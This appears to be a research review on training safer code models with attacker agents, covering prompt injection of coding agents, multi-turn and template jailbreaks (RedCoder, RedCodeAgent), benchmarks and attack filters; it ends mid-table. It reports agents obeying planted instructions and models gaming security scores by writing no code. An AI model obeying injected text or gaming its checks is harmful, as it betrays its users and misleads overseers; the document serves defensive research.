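# Simulated attackers as a source of training data for safer code models

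## How code models fail and how attacks on them are simulated

A code model is a language model that writes, completes, edits or explains software. A coding agent is a code model that can also run commands, edit files and use other tools. Developers test both by red-teaming, a practice from computer security in which testers act as attackers to find unsafe behavior before real attackers do. People first did this by hand, but increasingly an AI system does it instead. This system, called an attacker agent, sends a request to the model under attack (the target model) and chooses its next request based on the reply. Developers can then train on the failures the attacker agent finds, hoping that the next version of the model will handle similar attacks safely.

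### Three kinds of failure

Code models fail most often when a user with no bad intent asks for ordinary software and gets code that works but that an attacker could exploit. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document importer that handles normal archives correctly but lets a specially made archive write files outside the importer's own folder. A user who checks only that documents import would miss the flaw. Wu and colleagues made 450 programming tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities, described only what the software should do, and ran hidden tests for function and security. Six coding agents produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that was both working and secure, at 25.1%. The benchmark favors difficult cases where programmers had already made mistakes, so the gap is probably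 smaller in everyday work.

Researchers sort such flaws by the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public, community-developed catalog of types of software weakness. Version 5.0, from October 2026, lists 956 types, according to CWE's *News & Events* (2026). To find flaws in bulk, many studies use a static analyzer, a program that looks for security flaws in code without running it. Analyzers are fast and repeatable. According to OWASP's *Source Code Analysis Tools*, they recognize certain well-known flaws, such as those that let a visitor's input run as a database command, but they often miss faults in authentication, access control and cryptography, and they raise many false alarms. A study that relies on an analyzer is in effect measuring the code that the analyzer flags. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by running a real attack against each finished program, which is more convincing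 but takes much more work.

Code models also fail in a different way when a user asks for malicious software, or for instructions on breaking into a system, and the model complies. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023), which describes an early benchmark from Meta, treated this as a separate risk from insecure code. The seven models in its case study complied with an average of 53% of requests for help with attacks and suggested insecure code in 30% of the ordinary programming tests. Those models are now old, but the study's observation that code by itself is neither malicious nor benign still holds. For example, a script that encrypts a home directory can protect its owner's privacy or form the core of ransomware. An analyzer cannot distinguish between these uses, so the judge (whatever decides that a reply counts as a failure) is usually a language model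 or a human expert who also considers what the user wanted.

Coding agents can also fail by obeying the wrong person. They read bug reports, comments and files written by strangers, who can plant instructions there to divert an agent from its user's task. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives instructions and data in a single stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart, as Nakibly and Babo (2026) explain in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, an agent may hold credentials that let it change a project, and planted instructions can then do real damage. Attacks are still rare in practice. Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million bug reports, comments and proposed changes for text hidden from human readers and found 43 attacks on other people's agents.

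In laboratory tests, where every run contains an attack, agents have often followed the attacker's instructions. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) reports tests with instructions planted in a project's test file. The attack succeeded against OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.4, 51.3% of the time when the user asked it to run the tests, but only 5.0% of the time when the user asked it to fix a bug. With the same model in another agent, OpenCode, the rates were 11.8% and 0%, respectively. A success rate for attacks on a model therefore means little without the agent and the task.

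The correct response depends on the case. A model should refuse a request for ransomware. An agent that meets a planted instruction should ignore it and continue with its user's task. A request for a document importer gives the model no reason to refuse, so it should usually write a secure importer, and refusing would also fail the user. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, complain that studies of "code security" routinely conflate tests that score refusals with tests that score the code itself.

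This confusion causes practical problems. Wu and colleagues note that an attempt that implements nothing passes every one of their security tests, so their main figure also requires working code. Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) met the same problem in training *PurpCode*, a safety-trained code model, where the model learned that writing no code is always "secure". They changed the scoring so that secure code earned the full reward of 1, a refusal without code earned 0.8, and vulnerable code earned 0. Refusals still earned most of the reward because some requests are malicious, and because Liu and colleagues judged that no code is better than vulnerable code.

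### Fixed lists and attackers that adapt

A developer can test for any of these failures with a fixed attack set, a list of prompts written in advance that does not change with the target's replies. For *Code Red!*, Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025) wrote 509 harmful programming requests by hand and gave them to 70 models. A trained classifier sorted the replies into four groups: plain refusals, refusals with some harmless information, compliance with a warning, and plain compliance. Every model received the same requests, so the results are easy to compare and anyone can repeat the test. Template attacks, which wrap one ready-made wording around many requests, have the same advantages.

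Such lists become less useful once nearly every model passes them, because they can no longer be used to rank models and they yield few failures for training data. By 2025, all six models that Liu and colleagues compared replied safely to at least 96.8% of 1,000 CyberSecEval-family requests for help with attacks, although the judge was more lenient than the original one. In July 2026, OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-Red* (2026) announcement that its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests.

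An attacker agent is meant to keep finding failures after that point. *RedCoder* (2025) describes one that converses with a code model over several turns and adapts each message to the model's last reply. This feedback distinguishes it from a fixed attack set, even one written with a language model's help. Bhatt and colleagues produced such a fixed set, using a language model to vary the wording of their prompts but finishing them before testing any target.

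Attacker agents differ a good deal in their details, but the same basic cycle underlies them:

1. The attacker agent receives a goal, for instance a particular CWE weakness, and makes an attempt. Against a code model this is a message. Against a coding agent it may be a text to plant in a file.
2. The target replies with an answer, some code, or a series of actions.
3. A judge decides whether the reply is a failure. It may be a static analyzer, a test that runs the code, a language model or a person.
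4. If the target has held firm, the attacker agent uses the reply, and often the verdict too, to choose its next attempt. It stops when it succeeds or when its allowance of turns runs out.
5. The system stores the result as an example.

A useful stored example contains the goal, the verdict and the whole exchange. *RedCoder* writes an exchange as a sequence of pairs (q₁, r₁), (q₂, r₂), …, (qₖ, rₖ), where q is a message from the attacker and r is the reply. The earlier pairs matter because a message that draws out insecure code at the fifth turn may look harmless on its own. The grounds for the verdict are also worth keeping, such as the CWE number and the lines of code at fault. For a coding agent, the record also needs the user's original task, the location of the planted text, and the commands the agent ran afterwards.

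In this cycle, the developer can attack one model and train another. Liu and colleagues generated their more elaborate attacks against Llama-3.3-70B, a freely available model from Meta, and then used them to train a different model. Using a stand-in is convenient, but an attack that works on it may not work on the model in training.

### Turning failures into training

A stored failure shows what the model should not have done. To learn from it, the model needs either a better reply to copy or a way of scoring new replies. Training a model on attacks so that it handles them safely is called adversarial training, and it takes several forms.

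In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a good reply to the stored prompt. To get these replies, Liu and colleagues had a model write eight candidates for each prompt, then kept one that passed their automatic checks, if any did. Preference training also uses the unsafe reply. It pairs that reply with a safe one to the same prompt and makes the safe one more probable relative to the unsafe one.

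Reinforcement learning needs no model answer, only the prompt and a judge. The model writes several new replies, the judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In the version that Liu and colleagues used, what counts is how a reply compares with the others to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward of this reply − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

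If every reply in the group is safe, or every one fails in the same way, no reply is better than the others and the model learns nothing from the prompt. An attack is therefore useful for training only while it succeeds some of the time but not always. As the model improves, the old attacks stop being useful one after another. This is perhaps the best theoretical reason to want an attacker that improves along with the model. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) uses self-play, in which attacker and defender train together, each against the other's current version.

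A developer can also leave the code model unchanged and train a separate filter on the stored examples to block dangerous requests before they reach the model or unsafe replies before they reach the user. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which the defending teams, between them, used all of these methods.

### Measuring attack and defense

If an attacker agent holds 200 conversations with a target and the judge finds a failure in 30 of them, the attack success rate is 15% and the defense success rate is 85%. If the same target refuses 8 of 100 harmless requests, its over-refusal rate is 8%. If training then lowers the attack success rate to 4% but raises over-refusal to 40%, the model has gained much of its safety by becoming less useful.

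Liu and colleagues tested an older training method, SafeCoder, on a 14-billion-parameter model. The share of secure code on one benchmark rose from 39.6% to 97.9%. But on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the share of appropriate answers fell from 86.8% to 23.2%, a drop that the security benchmark alone would not have shown. Their judge counted both refusals and irrelevant answers against the model.

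Attack success rates also depend on what counts as one try. The 200 conversations in the example might have been ten tries at each of 20 goals. If the 30 successes fell on 12 of those goals, the attacker reached 60% of its goals at least once. A study that counted as Wallace and colleagues do in some of their tests would then report 60% instead of 15%, even though the target behaved the same way. Differences between test sets make rates even harder to compare. Young and Moody reviewed thirteen collections of malicious coding prompts, ranging in size from 100 to 12,662 prompts, and declined to pool the refusal rates because the collections measure different things.

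### Finding failures and learning from them

The method originated outside programming. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind had one language model write half a million questions for a chatbot, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies as offensive. By comparison, human testers wrote all 38,961 attacks in the dataset Anthropic released that year with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Perez and colleagues also had the attacking model carry on whole dialogues, and found that offensive replies became more frequent as the dialogues went on. They proposed retraining the chatbot on their findings but left that to future work.

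Even if an attacker agent finds more failures than a fixed attack set, the data it produces may not train a safer model. When Perez and colleagues trained their attacker by reinforcement learning, its questions drew offensive replies from a chatbot more than 40% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the original questions. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because it had found one weak spot. Training on that data might have taught the chatbot little beyond how to handle questions about invisibility. An attacker that succeeds less often but finds more varied failures could well produce better training data.

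A false alarm by the judge makes one count slightly wrong in a test, but in training it teaches the model that good code was a mistake.

Comparing attackers and comparing the training data they produce require different experiments. To compare attackers, a researcher can give each the same target, the same judge and the same number of tries. To compare their data, the researcher has to train copies of one model by the same method on equal amounts of data from each attacker, then test the copies for over-refusal and on attacks from other sources. Wallace and colleagues argue that models quickly overfit to the attack patterns in limited collections and stay vulnerable to an adversary that adapts. A high attack success rate alone is not enough to establish this claim about training.

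## Fixed and template-based attack sets

Fixed attack sets are the natural baseline for an attacker agent, because an agent that finds no more failures than a fixed list of prompts is not worth the extra effort. Developers have also made training data without an attacker, from collections of vulnerable code or from tasks prepared in advance. In both uses, the results depend heavily on how code is judged insecure, as three well-known public sets show.

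### How the main sets work

CyberSecEval has separate tests for insecure code and for help with attacks. For the first, Bhatt and colleagues wrote 189 static-analysis rules covering 50 CWE types in eight programming languages. They ran the rules on open-source code and turned the insecure lines they found into tests. The tested model either continues the ten lines before the flaw or follows an instruction that a language model wrote from the surrounding code. The same rules are then applied to the reply, and the score is the share of replies with nothing flagged. When Bhatt and colleagues labeled 50 replies per language by hand, 96% of the flagged code was insecure, and the rules had flagged 79% of the insecure code.

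A flaw that no rule covers therefore never enters this test. The rules also seem less reliable on the set's own samples. In *CWEval*, Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) found that the rules flagged only 562 of the 1,916 supposedly vulnerable samples, because many are fragments with syntax errors or missing dependencies. Yet Bhatt and colleagues designed their rule-based tool to handle incomplete code. Liu and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the rules with Amazon's CodeGuru analyzer.

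For the second test, security professionals wrote sentence fragments, combined them in every possible way and had a language model vary the results. This produced 100 prompts for each of ten categories in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods. A pattern matcher picks out the refusals, and two language models judge whether the other replies would help an attacker. In a hand check of 465 replies, 94% of those that this judge flagged were harmful, and it caught 84% of the harmful ones. Liu and colleagues nevertheless replaced this judge too, because it often flagged general explanations that no attacker could act on.

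In *CodeLMSec Benchmark*, Hajipour, Hassler and colleagues (2023) showed two language models examples of vulnerable code and had them write opening lines that might lead a model to produce similar code. They generated 50 of these prompts for each weakness and selected 20, checking which ones led to vulnerable code. The final set has 280 prompts, 200 in Python and 80 in C, and covers 13 CWE types. CodeQL, GitHub's static analyzer, checks the generated code for vulnerabilities. This is a step toward an attacker agent, since a model's failures help determine which prompts are kept, but no prompt changes in response to a reply.

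Hajipour and colleagues also tested whether such prompts work on models other than the one that wrote them. Prompts from ChatGPT led ChatGPT to write vulnerable Python code in 1,659 of 2,050 attempts, but led CodeGen, an older model, to do so in only 707. Prompts from CodeGen succeeded in 466 of 1,545 attempts on CodeGen and 617 on ChatGPT. So the prompts transfer between models, but a model's score may depend partly on which models helped write the test.

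CodeLMSec does not check whether the code works, so a model that is weak at programming can still score well. Of the five models in its first ranking, CodeGen wrote the fewest vulnerable Python programs, 108 from 200 prompts, and ChatGPT came third with 118. But on HumanEval, a common programming test, CodeGen solved 29.3% of the tasks, while ChatGPT solved 73.2%.

Peng and colleagues built CWEval to test whether the same program is both functional and secure. It has 119 tasks covering 31 CWE types in five languages, and no task description mentions security. One group of tests checks that the program does its job. Another runs it on hostile input and checks how it behaves, for example whether it hangs or reads memory it should not. Each task also comes with a secure solution and a working but insecure one, which proves that the flaw is real and avoidable.

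The main score is the chance that at least one of k attempts both works and is secure. If a model writes n programs for a task and c of them pass both groups of tests, then

func-sec@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. A model that passes with 20 of 100 programs scores 20% on that task for one attempt and about 90% for ten. In the original tests, GPT-4o wrote working code 80.8% of the time on a single attempt, but code that was also secure only 50.2% of the time.

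Template attacks are an easy way to enlarge a set of harmful requests. MalwareBench, one of the thirteen sets that Young and Moody reviewed, uses eleven known attack methods to turn 320 requests into 3,520 prompts. Across 29 models, the average refusal rate fell from 60.9% for the plain requests to 39.9% for the altered ones. But templates can lose their effect. When Liu and colleagues wrapped harmful requests in templates that people had shared publicly, the share of safe replies from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B rose from 91.8% to 96.3%. A different published template lowered it to 77.3%.

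### Training data without an adaptive attacker

Two early methods for training safer code models, SVEN (2023) and SafeCoder (2024), learn from the contrast between vulnerable code and its repaired version. SVEN learns a prefix, a short series of numbers placed before the prompt, which steers the code model toward secure code without changing the model itself. *SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 149 papers on AI for code, lists SVEN's data as 1,606 hand-picked samples from nine CWE types. SafeCoder fine-tunes the model on 465 samples from 23 CWE types, along with general instruction data.

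Real repairs appear to be scarce, judging by these numbers. ProSec, another early method, instead synthesizes programming tasks that are likely to make a model write flawed code. It can in principle produce much more data, but the tasks do not depend on how the target model replied to earlier ones.

SafeCoder's original evaluation found a large gain in security with no loss of function, but it measured the two on different tasks. Peng and colleagues ran the released model on CWEval and compared it with the same model before SafeCoder training. The share of single attempts that produced working code fell from 30.8% to 15.4%, and the share that produced code both working and secure fell from 13.8% to 7.4%. They suspect the model had learned to avoid security-sensitive code altogether.

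Liu and colleagues' comparison on a 14-billion-parameter model covered both SafeCoder and ProSec:

| Share of replies | Before training | SafeCoder | ProSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code, CyberSecEval | 64.9% | 74.4% | 75.5% |
| Secure code, CodeLMSec | 39.6% | 97.9% | 52.1% |
| Working and secure code, CWEval (Python) | 48.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% |
| Safe replies to attack requests, CyberSecEval | 99.1% | 99.5% | 82.5% |
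| Proper answers to harmless security requests, CyberSecEval | 90.1% | 26.3% | 94.3% |
| Correct code, HumanEval+ | 79.9% | 48.8% | 82.3% |

The CWEval scores confirm that much of SafeCoder's gain on CodeLMSec came from the model becoming less useful. ProSec did better overall, though its model became more likely to help with attacks. The CWEval scores are all multiples of four points, which suggests about 25 tasks, so ProSec's model may have solved only two more tasks than the original model.

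This older kind of data did help somewhat against conversations that university teams had written to attack a different model in a tournament. The share of secure code rose from 47.9% to 67.9% with SafeCoder and to 58.0% with ProSec. The security analyzer did not test whether the code worked, so part of SafeCoder's advantage may again come from code that does nothing useful.

### An audit with altered prompts

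*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether three such methods, SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec, still work after small changes to the prompt. PromSec changes the prompt instead of the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo writes code and an analyzer checks it. If the analyzer finds a flaw, a second network repairs the code, and the system derives a better prompt from the repaired version. This repeats until the analyzer finds no flaws or the system reaches its limit on rounds.

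GPT-4o altered the comments and other context around each task but left the task and its tests unchanged. One alteration reversed the security advice in the comments, and another rewrote them as a beginner's informal question. Others removed most of the comments or, for PromSec, added misleading comments or useless code. GPT-4o did not see the target's replies, so the test used prepared variations rather than an attacker agent.

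The first round used each method's own measure of security. SVEN, on a CodeGen model with 2.7 billion parameters, started at 93.7% secure code. It lost 13.1 percentage points when the advice was reversed and about 9 when the comments were turned into a question. SafeCoder, on CodeLlama-7B, started at 89.0% and lost 8.4 and 2.7 points, respectively. PromSec started at 88% and improved under every alteration, reaching 98% in one case. Tessa and colleagues suggest that harder inputs triggered more rounds of repair, but they distrust the result because it relies on a single analyzer, Bandit.

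The reversed advice is also a questionable test of robustness, because a model that follows a comment telling it to skip a check is arguably doing what its user asked. The informal questions are a cleaner test, and SafeCoder's loss on them is small.

For the second round, Tessa and colleagues gave all three methods the same Python tasks from a benchmark called CodeSecEval, whose unit tests check both function and security. The results were far worse, even before any alteration:

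| Share of expected programs | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL finds no flaw | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| Does not run correctly | 46.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |
| Passes the unit tests | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Passes, with reversed advice | 1.3% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Passes, with an informal question | 2.1% | 1.3% | 4.8% |

SVEN and SafeCoder often produced no output. With informal questions, SafeCoder produced only 45.7% of the expected programs and SVEN 55.5%. PromSec always produced output, but up to 76.0% of it did not work. In one case, the task was to write a function that creates an encryption key. PromSec's code created a sound key but never defined the function, so every test failed. PromSec's loop rewards code that satisfies an analyzer, and the repeated rewriting can move the code away from what the user wanted.

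The audit's main finding is that secure and working code "collapses" to between 3% and 17% under attack. Those figures come from a measure that is supposed to count a program only if it passes the unit tests and is approved by GPT-4o and two analyzers. But the rates are higher than those for the unit tests alone, which would be impossible if the rule had been applied as described. For SVEN and SafeCoder, they almost exactly match GPT-4o's verdicts. The unit-test figures in the table are therefore safer to use, and they show that most of the shortfall existed before anyone altered a prompt.

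The joint results do not include the original models, so it is unclear how much of that shortfall the training caused. The original models were already weak at programming. The 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen model solved only 14.0% of HumanEval tasks on the first attempt without SVEN, and 11.7% with it. The audit gives good reason to distrust security scores that don't measure whether the code works, but it provides little evidence of how a current model would react to the same alterations.

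### What fixed sets do well

Running a fixed set is cheap. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, gave CWEval to 32 models and collected 100 programs per task from each. Eight commercial models produced 95,200 programs within a $600 budget, or less than one cent per program, but the 20 open-weight models needed a computing cluster. Good tests also take a lot of human work to write. Peng and colleagues say a shortage of people kept CWEval to 119 tasks. *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (2025), which presents another fixed set, uses a language model as judge, partly because security tests take time to run and reliable results require many of them.

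The same tasks can also track models over several years. Santos de Moura and colleagues reused the original CWEval results for four older models and compared them with newer ones task by task. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of programs that worked but were insecure fell by 17.5 percentage points. This share did not change significantly between Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, its flagship models, because functional correctness improved about as fast as security. If an attacker agent wrote new prompts for every model, it would be harder to distinguish progress in the model from luck in the attack.

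This advantage disappears when researchers change the judge. Liu and colleagues did this with CyberSecEval, so scores from their version can't be compared with scores from the original, even though the prompts are the same. Human or automated labels can also vary, and Young and Moody found that none of their thirteen sets of malicious requests came with a standard measure of agreement between raters on what counts as a refusal.

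Because the tasks are public and finite, researchers can also find out why a model failed. The newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek did worse than their predecessors on a weakness that lets an attacker exhaust a computer's resources. Santos de Moura and colleagues read the programs the models wrote and found a common cause. The older models' programs used a plain text search, while the newer models' programs accepted complex search patterns from the user, and a hostile user can choose a pattern that takes an extremely long time to process. A developer can turn such an explanation directly into training examples.

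### Where fixed sets fall short

Narrow coverage is the best-supported objection to these sets. CWEval's 31 weakness types are a small part of the CWE catalog, although many of the rest would be hard to test in a short program. Wu, Li and colleagues found that Python and toy problems dominate the benchmarks. Testing only in Python can miss weaknesses that are common in other languages. On CWEval tasks that involve checking a digital signature, 73% of the working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4% of the Python ones, because the usual Python library requires the programmer to name the permitted algorithm. Expanding a set automatically does not fully solve the problem of narrow coverage. *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* reports that its set, which grew from 54 scenarios, is still limited by their diversity. Young and Moody found that sets of malicious requests include little on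 firmware, hardware or attacks through software suppliers.

CyberSecEval's single-turn prompts are a weakness, as Bhatt and colleagues acknowledged at the start, but a fixed set can contain longer conversations. MOCHA, another set in Young and Moody's review, spreads a malicious goal over several harmless-looking requests, which lowered one 14-billion-parameter model's refusal rate by 54.1 percentage points. Because these requests are written in advance, they still do not change when the model refuses or misunderstands.

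The evidence on leakage is weaker. Bhatt and colleagues warned that models may have trained on the public code used in their tests, and they recorded where each sample came from so that developers could exclude it. Liu and colleagues removed CyberSecEval, CodeLMSec and CWEval code from their training material and found no prompts that overlapped heavily with the tests. Hajipour and colleagues proposed replacing their prompts regularly. None of this work measures how far leakage has raised scores. CWEval's recent results are some evidence against wholesale memorization. Its secure solutions have been public since January 2025, yet nearly every model still fails to remove line breaks from text before writing it to a log, which lets an attacker forge entries.

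Whether a set is saturated depends on the kind of requests it contains. CyberSecEval's openly malicious requests no longer distinguish the leading models from one another, but CWEval's ordinary programming tasks still do. Among the newest flagship models that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested, the share of programs that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro), with no attacker involved. It is therefore easy for an attacker agent to outperform a set of openly malicious requests. To elicit insecure code, the agent has to improve on ordinary prompts that already produce many failures.

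## Laboratory comparisons of attacker agents with existing attacks

Two attacker agents for code, RedCoder and RedCodeAgent, had much higher success rates in tests than earlier automated attacks. RedCoder talks to code models until they write insecure code, while RedCodeAgent tries to make coding agents carry out harmful actions or write malware. But many of the earlier attacks did worse than simply making the request, so beating them is by itself only weak evidence that the new agents are effective.

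### How RedCoder learns to attack

RedCoder learns from practice conversations that involve four programs. The attacker, OpenAI's GPT-4o, receives a programming task prone to a particular weakness and talks to the defender for up to five turns. The defender is Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. A filter checks the conversation after each of the defender's replies. If it classifies the conversation as unsafe, it replaces the reply with a refusal, and the attacker can try again. When the conversation ends, the evaluator, Amazon's CodeGuru analyzer, checks all the code in it. The attacker makes 20 attempts at each task and receives the whole conversation and the evaluator's findings before its next attempt.

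The analyst is a language model that looks for tasks where the attacker failed and then succeeded. It compares the two conversations, summarizes what the attacker changed, and adds the summary to a library.

According to *RedCoder*, this practice produced 2,098 successful conversations. The developers fine-tuned another copy of Llama3-8B-Instruct on them to write the attacker's next message. RedCoder consists of that model and the library. After each exchange with a new target, it finds the most similar exchange among the past successes and uses the attached summary to guide its next message.

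### What RedCoder's comparison measured

The test had 170 tasks covering 43 CWE types. Some tasks named a weakness and asked for code that contained it, while others, written by GPT-4o, described the unsafe behavior in more natural terms. A conversation counted as a success if CodeGuru flagged a weakness of any type in at least one reply.

| Conversations with flagged code | CodeLlama-7B | CodeGemma-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B |
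|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 9.4% | 23.5% | 14.7% | 9.4% |
| GCG | 2.4% | 1.8% | 33.1% | 22.5% |
| AutoDAN | 1.8% | 0.6% | 1.8% | 2.9% |
| CoA-Feedback | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.6% | 0.7% |
| ActorAttack | 1.8% | 12.4% | 8.2% | 8.8% |
| RedCoder | 39.4% | 61.2% | 65.3% | 40.0% |

GCG and AutoDAN use automated search to find a single message that works. CoA-Feedback and ActorAttack hold conversations, as RedCoder does. These earlier attacks did worse than the direct request in 14 of the 16 comparisons, and the two conversational ones did worse on all four models. So holding a conversation cannot by itself explain RedCoder's success.

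*RedCoder*'s explanation is that the earlier attacks have a different goal. GCG and AutoDAN search for wording that makes a model start its reply by agreeing. The conversational attacks use a language model to judge whether a reply is harmful or fits the request. A code model can pass either test and still write secure code.

A separate study, *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It tested CoA and ActorBreaker, a method from ActorAttack's developers, on 159 general harmful requests. Against Llama-3-8B, a model about as large as RedCoder's targets, CoA succeeded on 34.6% of the requests and ActorBreaker on 18.9%, even though the budget was small and all three judges had to agree that an attack had succeeded. These attacks work reasonably well on the requests they were designed for, but much less well at eliciting flawed code.

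RedCoder, by contrast, learned only from conversations in which CodeGuru had found a flaw. It probably learned something about code security, but it may also have learned what CodeGuru tends to flag, and CodeGuru also scored the test. A doctoral student who read 20 of RedCoder's conversations agreed with CodeGuru on 18 of them, so most of the flaws seem to be real. The student did not check the other attacks, so it is unclear whether CodeGuru missed more of the flaws they produced.

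RedCoder also practiced on some of the test tasks. *RedCoder* gives the number as 43, but 20 attempts at each would produce at most 860 conversations, far fewer than 2,098. The developers must have run the practice more than once or used more tasks. They also tested RedCoder on 20 weakness types it had never practiced. It succeeded against Qwen2.5-Coder 65.0% of the time, almost exactly its original rate, so memorized tasks do not explain the result.

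In the same test, RedCoder without its library succeeded 58.75% of the time. Judging by the percentages, the test probably used about 80 conversations, so the library would account for only five more successes. Most of the attacker's success therefore seems to come from fine-tuning on successful conversations.

The direct requests are a weak baseline. They drew flagged code from the four models only 9% to 24% of the time, even though some asked for a flaw by name. The ordinary programming prompts in CyberSecEval and CodeLMSec often drew insecure code at higher rates, though with other models and analyzers. Naming a weakness may alert the model to it, so RedCoder might have a smaller lead over ordinary prompts than over direct requests. The RedCoder paper also reports a 42.85% success rate against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but gives no direct-request rate for comparison.

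Adapting to the target model's replies may well help too. In three successful conversations that the developers picked at random, CodeGuru first found flaws in the second, third and fourth replies respectively. But a prepared series of messages might have had the same effect. To find out, a researcher could record RedCoder's messages to one model, send them unchanged to another, and compare the result with that of a live conversation. The recorded messages would still reflect the attacker's knowledge of security but would not adapt to the replies.

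### How budgets and judges change the ranking

Weak baselines are a wider problem in research on conversational attacks. Zhang, Wei and colleagues ran five such attacks, first with each method's original settings and judge, and then under equal conditions. These allowed each attack at most ten exchanges with the target and no restarts, and an attack counted as successful only if all three judges agreed.

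The ranking changed. Against GPT-4o, the success rate of an attack called Foot-In-The-Door fell from 86.8% to 17.6%, mostly because of the stricter judging. Crescendo fell only from 74.2% to 67.3% and took first place. For ActorBreaker, the smaller budget alone cut the success rate from 64.8% to 30.8%. A new attack can therefore appear to beat an old one because it had more tries or a more lenient judge.

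RedCoder's comparison avoids the most obvious version of this problem. CodeGuru judged every attack, CoA-Feedback had up to 20 iterations, and ActorAttack had three conversations of up to five turns for each task. But RedCoder had already done much of its searching during practice runs, where it could learn from CodeGuru's verdicts, and the other attacks had no such preparation. A fairer test would train or adjust the other attacks with the same verdicts.

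Zhang, Wei and colleagues also provide some evidence that adapting helps. Two of the five attacks write each new message based on the conversation so far, and these two ranked highest on all four targets in the equal test. The methods also differ in other ways, and the requests were not specifically about code security, but this is better evidence that interaction helps than RedCoder's comparison.

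### A filter trained on attack conversations

RedCoder also tested a filter for the defender, trained on 800 conversations from an earlier round of practice that had no filter. In each conversation, CodeGuru located the first reply with a flaw. Everything before that reply became a safe example, and everything up to and including it became an unsafe one.

They then put the filter between RedCoder and three of the target models. In one version of the test, they applied it to each exchange separately, and in the other, to the whole conversation so far.

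| Conversations with flagged code | No filter | Filter reads each exchange | Filter reads whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 39.4% | 39.4% | 20.2% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 61.2% | 61.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 65.3% | 64.3% | 54.7% |

Reading the whole conversation cut the rate by more than half for CodeGemma but by only about a sixth for Qwen. An ordinary filter, Meta's Llama Guard 3, detected 15.63% of a set of successful attacks, compared with 68.75% for the trained filter. *RedCoder* gives the size of this set as 500 conversations, but neither percentage is possible with exactly 500, so the test may have been smaller. Llama Guard is designed to detect harmful content, so its low detection rate for security flaws in ordinary code is not surprising.

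*RedCoder* concludes that single exchanges rarely look malicious and that the danger comes from the combined context. That may be true of the attacker's messages, but it is less convincing for the replies. CodeGuru checks only the code, without the rest of the conversation, and it found every flaw that the test counted. The single exchanges therefore contained the information needed to detect those flaws, but the filter failed to use it.

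The training data may be the reason. The unsafe example in each pair is longer than the safe one, so the filter may have learned partly to flag conversations for being long. It would then classify a single exchange as safe whatever code it contained.

The filter's training data came from the same kind of practice that produced RedCoder, and the developers do not report testing it on a different kind of attack. The test against RedCoder was demanding in one respect, because RedCoder had learned from conversations that got past this filter. The developers did not test the filter on harmless programming conversations, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

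A developer could also run CodeGuru on every reply, which would by definition catch every flaw this test counted. RedCoder's developers ran it only at the end of each conversation, to save time and computing power. A trained filter is more useful if it is faster than CodeGuru or catches flaws CodeGuru misses, but the experiment didn't measure either.

### How RedCodeAgent works

*RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that attacks coding agents. GPT-4o mini directs the attack. It first sends the harmful request unchanged, and if that fails, it can reword the request itself or use one of five tools. Four are earlier attack methods for general harmful requests, and the fifth is made for code. The attacker can use several tools in succession and has up to 35 steps for each case.

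The target works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where harmful code can run without damaging anything outside. If the goal is to delete a sensitive file, a script checks whether the file is gone. The attacker then gets feedback on whether the target refused, tried and failed, or did what the attacker wanted, and why. The script's check is stronger evidence than a language model's assessment of the code, because code that looks dangerous may not work.

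After a success, RedCodeAgent stores the goal, the steps it took and its own reflections on the attack. For each new case it retrieves the three past successes with the highest scores:

score = similarity of the scenarios + similarity of the detailed descriptions − 0.02 × number of steps

The last term favors short attacks. The memory starts empty and fills during the test, so successes on earlier cases help with later ones. This setup is reasonable for a developer who wants to find as many failures as possible, but the single tools could not improve during the test in the same way.

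### RedCodeAgent against fixed sets and single tools

Guo and colleagues used three fixed sets of requests. RedCode-Exec has 810 requests to carry out risky operations, 30 for each of 27 scenarios. RedCode-Gen has 160 requests for malware, and RMCbench provided 182 for malicious code. The main targets were OpenCodeInterpreter, which runs on a 6.7-billion-parameter model, and an agent based on ReAct, a common design in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting.

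| Attack success rate | Plain request | Best single tool | RedCodeAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeInterpreter, RedCode-Exec | 55.5% | 54.7% | 72.5% |
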